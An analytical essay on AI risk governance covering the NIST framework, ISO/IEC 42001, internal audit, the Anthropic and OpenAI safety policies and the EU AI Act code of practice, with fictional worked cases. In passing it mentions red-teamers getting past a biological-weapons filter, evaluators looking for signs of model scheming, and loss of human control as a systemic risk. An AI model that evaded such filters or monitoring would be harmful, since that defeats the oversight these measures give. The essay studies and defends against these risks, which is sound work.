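A fictional example shows how the framework and the standard apply to one risk. A developer is about to release an assistant that answers questions about medicines, and expects 200,000 questions a day. Pharmacists check 60,000 test answers and find 12 with a dose wrong enough to injure someone. That is one answer in 5,000, or 40 a day at the expected usage.

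The developer assumes that one in 20 people who receive such an answer will act on it and be injured, which makes two injuries a day. It also assumes that one injury in ten will need hospital treatment, giving 0.2 hospital admissions a day, or 73 a year. Before testing, the developer had set its tolerance at ten admissions a year, so it cannot release the assistant in its current form.

NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The developer could avoid the risk by having the assistant refuse all questions about doses. It could transfer some of the risk by buying insurance, which would cover the cost of an overdose but not prevent one. It chooses to mitigate the risk by adding a filter that compares each dose with a pharmacy database and blocks answers that don't match. In tests, the filter catches 90 per cent of the dangerous answers. Four a day still get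 through, and the expected number of admissions falls to 7.3 a year. A manager accepts the remaining risk, and the assistant goes on sale.

NIST has published a table that matches its subcategories to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The matches below mostly follow NIST's table, but the last row cites the clause under which management must accept the remaining risk.

| Entry | Figure | NIST | ISO/IEC 42001 | What someone has to judge |
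|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily uses | 200,000 questions | Map 1.1 | 6.1.4, impact assessment | How many people will use it, and for what |
| Rate of harmful outputs | 1 in 5,000 | Measure 2.6 | 8.2, risk assessment in operation | Which errors are dangerous, and whether the test questions resemble real ones |
| Severity | 73 hospital admissions a year | Map 5.1 | 6.1.2, risk assessment | How many people act on a wrong answer, and whether lesser injuries count |
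| Tolerance | 10 admissions a year | Map 1.5 | 6.1.1, risk criteria | How much harm is acceptable |
| Mitigation | Filter catches 90 per cent | Manage 1.3 | 6.1.3, risk treatment | Whether the filter will work as well outside the tests |
| Remaining risk | 7.3 admissions a year | Manage 1.4 | 6.1.3, approval by management | Whether the benefits justify it |

The final figure is less precise than it looks. The pharmacists found only twelve errors, so by chance alone the true rate could easily be about half or nearly twice what they measured. A 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate gives a range of about 4 to 13 remaining admissions a year, and the upper end is over the limit. The assumption that one person in 20 acts on a dangerous answer is untested. If the true share is one in ten, the remaining admissions double to 14.6 a year.

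Growth in use can also break the limit, even if the model stays the same. Above about 274,000 questions a day, expected admissions exceed ten a year. NIST's framework (Measure 2.4) and ISO/IEC 42001 (clause 9.1) both call for monitoring after release, which should catch this if the developer tracks expected admissions per year. If the developer had instead set its tolerance as a rate, such as one admission per seven million questions, growth could keep increasing the number of admissions without ever breaking the limit.

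The choice of ten admissions is the largest judgement. The developer could have chosen 100 and released the assistant without a filter. A certifier could question its reasoning, but ISO sets no figure that would let the certifier overrule it. Neither text requires any payment to the roughly seven people a year who are still expected to go to hospital.

### The case against certificates, and the reply

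The main criticism of certification is that it assesses a developer's management processes rather than how its AI systems behave. An auditor can confirm that the developer of the medicines assistant has risk criteria, test records and a signed approval without finding out whether the assistant gives safe advice. CEPA likewise says that the certificates large developers hold do not guarantee that ChatGPT is accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. CEPA still sees value in them because they give corporate customers evidence that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI.

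A related objection is that nobody outside the company sets the risk limit, whereas in aviation the US regulator does. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, cite the regulator's limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. They argue that regulators should set the tolerance for AI too, through a democratically legitimate process, and that until then developers should at least state their own openly. Otherwise a developer still sets a tolerance through its choice of safeguards, but few outsiders can tell what it is, and the risk can keep rising as models improve.

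Campos and colleagues also propose a way to connect a tolerance with test results. A developer picks one measurable sign of risk and another that its safeguards work. It then uses the tolerance and the measured risk to calculate how good the safeguards must be. In the example, a limit of ten admissions and an error rate of one in 5,000 mean that the filter must catch at least 86 per cent of dangerous answers. If the developer cannot reach the required level, it should pause development until it can.

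This is harder for the severe risks that frontier developers worry about most, because nobody has a record of past cases to count. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for instance, which hacking task a model would have to perform to give a criminal group a ten-percentage-point better chance of getting malware into a large American company. That would link test scores to real-world risk, but the estimate would only be as good as the experts' guesses.

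NIST answers the call for a fixed limit by saying that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use. This is hard to dispute for a framework that covers medical advice, film recommendations and warehouse robots, because a limit strict enough for medical advice would be absurd for film recommendations. But the argument only shows that one number cannot fit every product. Aviation has a limit for aircraft, and health regulators could set one for medicines assistants, which a company would then enter under Map 1.5. NIST allows for this by telling companies to follow existing rules on risk tolerance in their sector and to define a "reasonable" tolerance only where no such rules exist.

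Defenders of process standards can also point out that a documented process makes failures traceable. Suppose 30 people went to hospital in the assistant's first year. Investigators could use the records to check whether the filter had missed more than it did in tests, more people had followed the advice than expected, or use had grown, and to see who had approved the release. Without the records, they would have little more than the developer's recollection. This is probably the best argument for the standard. But the records help outsiders only if they can get them, and ISO requires a company to make even its list of necessary controls available to them only "as appropriate".

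NIST warns that people can game or oversimplify risk measurements, and that laboratory results may differ from what happens in use. It also acknowledges that using its framework will not by itself give a company the right incentives.

### How the standards compare with developers' own frameworks

Frontier developers have mostly written their own safety frameworks instead of starting from the standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), by a team led from the University of Oxford, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and its AI companion, ISO/IEC 23894. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because that standard governs how a company runs its processes in general, and risk management is only one part of that. The findings are still relevant to ISO/IEC 42001, since ISO refers users of that standard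 to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on managing risk.

Ziosi and colleagues find that developers are more concrete than the standards about what happens at each risk threshold. Meta, for example, ties its thresholds to decisions to stop development, withhold release, or release. Developers also specify when a first test should lead to a deeper one, and they describe safeguards that the standards rarely mention, such as misuse filters and gradual release. Several provide for incident reporting or outside testing, which the general risk standards mostly lack.

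The standards provide a clearer basis for setting thresholds than developers' own frameworks do. Developers usually define thresholds by what a model can do, and seldom connect these capabilities to the likelihood or severity of harm. As a result, it is unclear whether two thresholds at the same level, such as one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research, represent the same amount of risk. Most developers' frameworks also start from a fixed list of dangers, whereas the standards call for companies to search for risks systematically and record what they don't know.

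The standards are hard to apply to general-purpose models, though. A company following them begins with a system's intended purpose and setting, as the developer of the medicines assistant could, but a frontier developer would have to learn its customers' purposes from contracts or from monitoring after release. Standards also change slowly, since ISO reviews its own every five years, and many frontier models will be released and replaced in that time. Ziosi and colleagues want future standards to combine the two approaches, with developers keeping their capability thresholds but justifying them in terms of likelihood and severity.

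### How voluntary standards gain legal effect

Legislators can make a voluntary standard part of a legal defence. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a company has a defence if it both discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. If it discovers the violation through testing or outside feedback instead, the defence does not require compliance with NIST's profile. The act refers to the most recent version of the profile, so a revision by NIST would change what Texas companies have to do to use the internal review defence.

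Colorado's AI act, as signed in 2024, required more. To use the defence, a company had to discover and cure the violation and otherwise comply with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. In 2025 legislators postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and continued to argue over its content. A company counting on this defence would therefore need to check the text now in force.

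California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. The law doesn't require them to adopt any particular standard, but they must follow the frameworks they publish, so a commitment to a standard in a framework becomes enforceable.

In the EU, a company that follows a "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. CEN, the European standards committee, approved the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's *Information technology*, 2023) on 13 March 2026 without changing the text, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. This made ISO/IEC 42001 a European standard, but not a harmonised one under the AI Act. To make it one, the European Commission would also have to publish a reference to it under the Act in the EU's Official Journal.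 The standard fits the Act imperfectly, because ISO's definition of risk, unlike the Act's, includes opportunities for the company. European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires of developers of high-risk systems.

Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital that buys the medicines assistant could require the developer to keep a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for that product, so that losing the certificate would be a breach. A public authority could set the same condition in a tender. If the clause asks only for "ISO 42001 certification", a certificate for another of the developer's products might satisfy it. Normally only the hospital could claim for breach, so a patient who took the wrong dose would need another legal ground.

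## Who is responsible for risk inside an AI company

NIST and ISO both expect someone to decide whether the risk that remains after treatment is acceptable, as a manager did for the medicines assistant. At a frontier developer, that person may badly want the release to go ahead, so it matters who can challenge the decision. Many banks and listed companies deal with this through the three lines model, which separates the people who take risks from those who oversee them and gives the board its own auditors to check both groups. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) credits the researcher Jonas Schuett as among the first to argue that such auditors could cover risks that tests of a model miss.

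### The three lines

In Schuett's version for AI companies, the first line is the research and product teams, which build the models and manage their risks. A research lead is responsible for one project, and a single executive, such as the chief scientific officer, is responsible for all of them. Schuett advises against splitting the executive role because that dilutes responsibility.

The second line supports and challenges these teams. It usually consists of a risk management team, lawyers and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. They write procedures, supply expertise that the developers lack, and track figures such as the number of incidents. Schuett would mostly leave technical safety and ethics teams out of the second line, because they rarely think of risk management as their job.

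Internal audit is the third line. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, normally through the board's audit committee. The auditors interview research leads, sit in on meetings and review key policies, and they can commission an outside audit. They don't build models or run the risk process, so they aren't reviewing their own work.

The board oversees management and can replace the chief executive or block a partnership. But most members of the board's audit committee are part-time directors from outside the company, who learn about it largely from the executives. Internal auditors give them a source of information that the executives do not control. The chief risk officer reports to a board committee as well as to the chief executive.

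The evidence that the model works is thin, as Schuett concedes. In a 2015 survey, 75 per cent of about 14,500 internal auditors said their organisation used it, yet there seem to be no good studies of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinationals in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk, but this is weak evidence because managers who have just been through an audit would like to think it helped.

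The model also has known weaknesses. Companies tend to reward developers for launching products. Risk managers who work closely with developers can come to share their outlook. They may also lack the technical knowledge to challenge developers, or not realise that they see only what the developers choose to show them. When there are several layers of checking, everyone may assume that someone else has caught the problem. Gomez and colleagues add problems that Schuett identified for frontier developers in particular, including that audits cause friction when releases come quickly and that it is hard to stay independent in a company run by its founders.

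### One finding, from test to release decision

A fictional case shows what each group contributes. A developer plans to release a model in three weeks. One test asks the model 100 questions about laboratory problems that a novice would have to solve to make a known biological weapon. The company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model answers 50 or more correctly. It answers 42 correctly, so it appears not to need them.

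An engineer then notices that the team counted 24 refusals as wrong answers. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked that time, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. The engineer asks a version of the model without refusal training the same 24 questions, and it answers 19 correctly, which brings the total to 61.

The research lead now has to decide what to report. The written procedure produced 42, and nobody outside the team knows about the refusals. The lead reports both figures, proposes a filter to block dangerous questions, and asks to keep the launch date.

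The risk team asks outside biologists whether the questions resemble what a novice would need to know, and they confirm that most do. It also has testers attack the filter, and they get past it in 6 of 40 attempts. The team advises against a general release, and the chief risk officer takes this advice to the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

Internal auditors examine how the wrong figure came about, but they don't repeat the test or vote on the release. They find that the developers began counting refusals as failures two releases ago without asking the risk team, and that two models already on sale passed under the same rule. They report this to the audit committee.

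The chief executive postpones the launch by a month while engineers improve the filter. The board accepts the delay and orders a retest of the two older models, which nobody in management had proposed.

If the research lead had reported only the 42, the risk team would probably have seen nothing to question. The auditors might still have found the scoring change, but perhaps not in time. A rapid audit takes six to eight weeks, according to Gomez and colleagues, and major models come out roughly every 110 days. The launch was three weeks away, so even an audit that began on the day of the test would have finished too late. Unless the board is willing to delay a release until the audit is finished, internal auditors mostly protect the public from mistakes in later releases.

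### Designing an internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier developer could set up such a team. They compare the options using professional auditing standards, theory on risk-based audit and the literature on AI governance, so their ratings of cost, independence and security risk are reasoned judgements rather than trial results.

The proposed mandate for internal auditors comes from ordinary corporate practice. The chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes an audit plan for about the next 12 months, which the board approves. The auditors report to the board and are organisationally separate from the product and safety teams. The auditors' pay should not depend on launching models.

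A company then has to choose what the auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels.

| Level | What auditors examine | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid and refusals and filters work | Direct evidence about the danger itself | Findings go out of date fastest, and the work needs scarce specialists |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection of model weights | Tests safeguards in real use, with methods that IT auditors already know | Cannot show how dangerous the model is |
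| Governance | Who decides, how concerns reach them, and whether the company follows its own framework | Cheapest, and findings last longest | The arrangements can look sound while technical safeguards fail |

The credit agency Equifax illustrates the last drawback. It had risk registers and incident policies, but it left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017. In the fictional case, an auditor who looked only at governance would have found the threshold, test result and signature in order and missed the error, which was in the scoring of individual answers.

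Staffing an internal audit team involves a trade-off between secrecy and credibility. Employees can see sensitive material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. Recruits from the safety team may also end up auditing controls they designed, so they need a cooling-off period. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other companies. However, it may have a conflict of interest if it also sells consulting to the same client, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, and it needs access to secrets that a frontier developer may be unwilling to share. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. The arrangement can change over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018 and had brought most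 of it in-house by 2024.

They propose a yearly audit of high-risk areas as the baseline, plus repeat audits after serious incidents, rapid reviews of unexpected problems, and automated monitoring of controls such as access logs. Each audit takes up the time of the safety staff it is meant to help, so more audits are not always better. Automated audit tools also need someone to check them.

The value of an audit depends largely on what the auditors can access. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to work, and written procedures show whether its controls are well designed. Auditors need interviews and incident records to learn whether staff follow those procedures. To check a model's safeguards, they also need technical material such as test results and logs. This material would do the most damage if it leaked, so Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, graded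 permissions and time-limited sessions. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, similarly restricted access to the internal reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to look for signs of scheming. If a company refuses technical access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can offer only limited assurance.

This last recommendation is easy to adopt and probably among the most useful. A board that reads "we found no problems" will draw a different conclusion if the next sentence explains that the auditors never saw the test results. No choice of staffing or schedule can settle the harder question of what happens when a board hears bad news and prefers to launch anyway. The EU's code of practice at least has signatories assign a named function to provide this assurance to the board.

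### What the companies do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish who makes their safety decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May and calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

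| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal experts draft a risk report, and colleagues criticise it | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
| The board's part | Hears of decisions afterwards, but must approve some risk reports | A board committee oversees decisions and can delay a release |
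| Reports of non-compliance | Named or anonymous, with a choice of recipients | The legal framework mentions staff escalating possible incidents, but no separate channel for breaches of the framework |
| Checks on the process | Regular internal review, and a roughly yearly outside review of procedure | An assessment of the legal framework at least every 12 months |
| Internal audit | The policy names no such function | The legal framework names no such function |

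Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, has an unusually broad job. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees how the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches. In the three lines model, the people who check decisions are separate from those who make them. The policy partly addresses the officer's dual role. Staff can take complaints to at least one executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients of any complaint about the officer.

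Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect those who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. AIWI, an organisation that works on whistleblowing in AI, examined an earlier version of the reporting rules and stressed that they covered only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct came under internal policies that Anthropic had not published. According to Anthropic (2026), an update in March 2026 added more reporting channels and a way for staff to make informal enquiries.

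Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, normally learn of a decision on a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have made it. The board and the trust must both approve the report in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose it. Requiring more approval in this case is sensible because any developer in a race can make that argument.

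According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025). On paper, OpenAI's directors have a more definite role before a launch than Anthropic's, although any board can pressure a chief executive it has the power to dismiss.

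The Frontier Governance Framework also assigns legal responsibility for compliance in California to OpenAI OpCo LLC, and for compliance with the EU code to OpenAI Ireland Limited. The Irish company's own directors oversee its compliance. Under the framework, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. A team following this practice should not have been satisfied with the result of 42 on the biological test in the fictional case.

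Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company that already had internal auditors in 2022. The audit departments of large technology companies have often neglected AI's risks to society, so these companies need to extend the work of an existing team, whereas a younger lab has to create one. Younger labs may get internal auditors when they go public, because internal audit is standard at listed companies. Anthropic, for example, filed an amended prospectus in November 2026. However, investors will mainly want the auditors to examine the accounts, so the biological tests might still go unaudited.

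Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's legal framework mainly cover catastrophes, so the disabled applicants wrongly rejected by a recruiter's software would have to look elsewhere in the company for someone responsible.

### How well the promises have held

The largest known retreat is Anthropic's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces this commitment to the policy's first version, in which the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that unconditional commitment.

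The company's reason is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses and the others carry on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses influence. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says in the policy that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

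Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model above its threshold for automating AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level have strong safety measures, it will delay if necessary to match them. Both promises depend on knowledge of rivals' unreleased models and precautions, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply.

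Smaller lapses became public because Anthropic reported them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one area to show a safety margin mentioned in its policy. It judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. Its new policy then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic's explanation that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing is plausible. But when a company relaxes a requirement it has missed, it makes compliance easier without necessarily making its models safer.

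Anthropic has kept other promises. The rewritten policy introduced a public list of safety goals, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method of finding ways around its biological weapons filters that was at least as effective as the combined efforts of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic assessed the result itself, but it had published the goal and the method of assessment beforehand, which makes it harder to claim success after the fact.

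The best independent evidence concerns a single risk, automated R&D. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews part of the assessment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave a more independent opinion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November after it had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

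Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the safety documentation for its newest model, dated the day before the filing, it had stated that the model itself had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The distinction between the company and the model matters because the policy requires an outside review only if a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The review by METR therefore seems to have gone beyond the policy's minimum, unless the trust requested it.

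Schuett had singled out OpenAI's Preparedness team as a rare example of a dedicated risk team at an AI lab. In August 2026 the company dissolved the team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. The reorganisation could have put risk specialists closer to the people building the models, but it could equally have left them reporting to managers with launch dates to meet, which the three lines model is supposed to prevent. The framework OpenAI published three months before the change lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to the framework.

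Two employees who resigned from AI companies that autumn criticised their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

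Two departures cannot show how a typical employee sees these companies, and neither account shows that a company broke a particular rule. Robinson's account deserves more weight on internal responsibility, because someone who writes safety reports is well placed to notice where the reports differ from practice. OpenAI's reply would be easier to assess if an internal auditor had told the board which controls were weak and whether the company had since fixed them.

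Anthropic has also shown that a company can pause releases without a rule requiring it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy had stated since April that the company could pause whenever it saw fit.

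### Rules that a company can rewrite

Companies have a reasonable case for writing their own rules. Anthropic revised its policy four times in the four and a half months after the February rewrite, and some of the changes fixed problems. For example, its threshold for automated research had to distinguish between AI that doubles researchers' productivity and AI that has the much larger effect of doubling the pace of progress. Version 3.4 changed the definition again, so that the threshold no longer counts as crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. If the first wording had been law, a legislature might have needed years to correct it.

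The same freedom makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change fixes a flaw in the policy or weakens it. The new definition may capture runaway progress better, as Anthropic argues, but it also excludes a situation in which AI is already doing much of the work. Other recent changes include some that strengthen oversight and some that weaken it. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

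How a company changes its rules therefore matters almost as much as the rules themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI can both change theirs without the consent of anyone outside the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company publishes the new text, with a list of differences, by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department manages changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and material ones go to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors "for oversight". OpenAI publishes them within 30 days of the update, so a new rule could apply for a month before the public sees it.

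California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks limits this freedom less than it might seem to. Anthropic calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses the state's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI designed the Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal baseline and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Both companies can therefore keep their more ambitious promises separate from the documents they wrote for regulators, and weakening those promises may then have no legal consequences.

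OpenAI has made one commitment that it presumably cannot change on its own. When it restructured as a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not its profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. Even with this duty, directors still need accurate information about the risks.

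Amodei now wants the law to do more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and evaluators who work inside companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic's scaling policy concludes that outside bodies should probably decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough, but notes that there are not yet any well-established organisations or procedures for outside review of risk reports like Anthropic's.

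## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is binding law, unlike the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies can change themselves. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking it. The Act covers companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever their headquarters are. Two of its sets of rules deal with risk management. One applies to high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring. The other applies to general-purpose models and puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk".

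The recruiter's software that wrongly rejected disabled applicants could fall under both the rules for high-risk systems and the rules for general-purpose models. The company that sells the software provides a high-risk system and must address the risk of discrimination. The developer of the underlying model is responsible for the model, and mainly for harm on a very large scale. A company that makes both the software and the model has both sets of duties. So far only the rules for models apply, because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems.

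### High-risk systems

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and revise its estimates as data from real use comes in. It must first remove the risks it can through design, rather than just warn customers about them, then add controls for those that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

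The developer must also set measures and thresholds before testing the system against them. The seller of the recruitment software, for example, might set a limit on how far rejection rates can differ between disabled applicants and others with the same qualifications. Like NIST and ISO, the Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not define an acceptable level.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures covering design, testing, data, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These also set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A small company can apply them in proportion to its size.

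Before selling the system, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system:

- For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including hiring, education, credit and migration, the developer assesses itself. It checks its own quality management system and technical documents, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.
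- For biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the developer may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved.
- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the developer follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

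So no outsider would have to examine the recruitment software before it went on sale. National authorities can investigate later, but many countries have been slow to prepare. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance.

The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the law firm WSGR explains. Articles 9 and 17 do not bind the seller of the recruitment software until the December 2027 date.

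### Article 55 and the code behind it

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

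The article is only a few lines long, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice with the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the copyright chapter includes a complaint channel for rights holders. The Commission published the third chapter, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, in July 2025. It contains ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk.

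The first is to write a safety and security framework. It must describe how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk, who is responsible, how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest danger level its models have reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before the model's release, then send an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. At least once a year, the company reviews the framework and any failures to follow it.

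Under the code, a developer can still change its framework, but it must explain every change in a log, and the AI Office sees the parts that the public does not. Purely voluntary policies do not give a regulator this information.

### Deciding whether a risk is acceptable

Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies and analyses its risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. It must also search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. This search requirement partly addresses Ziosi and colleagues' criticism that developers start from a fixed list of dangers.

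For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must justify why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and people can get around safeguards.

A signatory may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model while any of its risks is unacceptable. The chapter makes no exception for a developer whose competitors are carrying on regardless, although such competition was Anthropic's reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. By signing the code, Anthropic has in a sense made a similar promise to the Commission. But the company still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and nothing obvious stops it from arguing in them that a risk is acceptable because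 other models already pose it.

The chapter is more demanding than a company's own procedure might be, as the fictional biological test shows. In that test, a developer counted 24 refusals as wrong answers and scored a model at 42 instead of 61. Signatories must give their testers enough engineering support to find refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. They must also test with methods at least as good as those of the people who might misuse the model. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a launch three weeks away would probably have been too soon.

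The developer puts the results in a model report, which the AI Office receives by the day of release. The report also gives the developer's reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which they would no longer hold, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test. If the developer in the fictional case had reported the 42 and attached five of the 100 answers at random, there would have been about a three in four chance that at least one was a refusal, which might have led an attentive official to ask how the developer had scored it.

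A company can release a model without the AI Office's approval. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit its full report on the model up to 15 business days late, as long as it provides a shorter one in the meantime. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless, for example, nothing about the model has changed. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

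### Responsibility and risk culture

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, much as the three lines model does. Companies can choose their own arrangement, but the code presumes that a company has met this part of the commitment if it adopts the following arrangement.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
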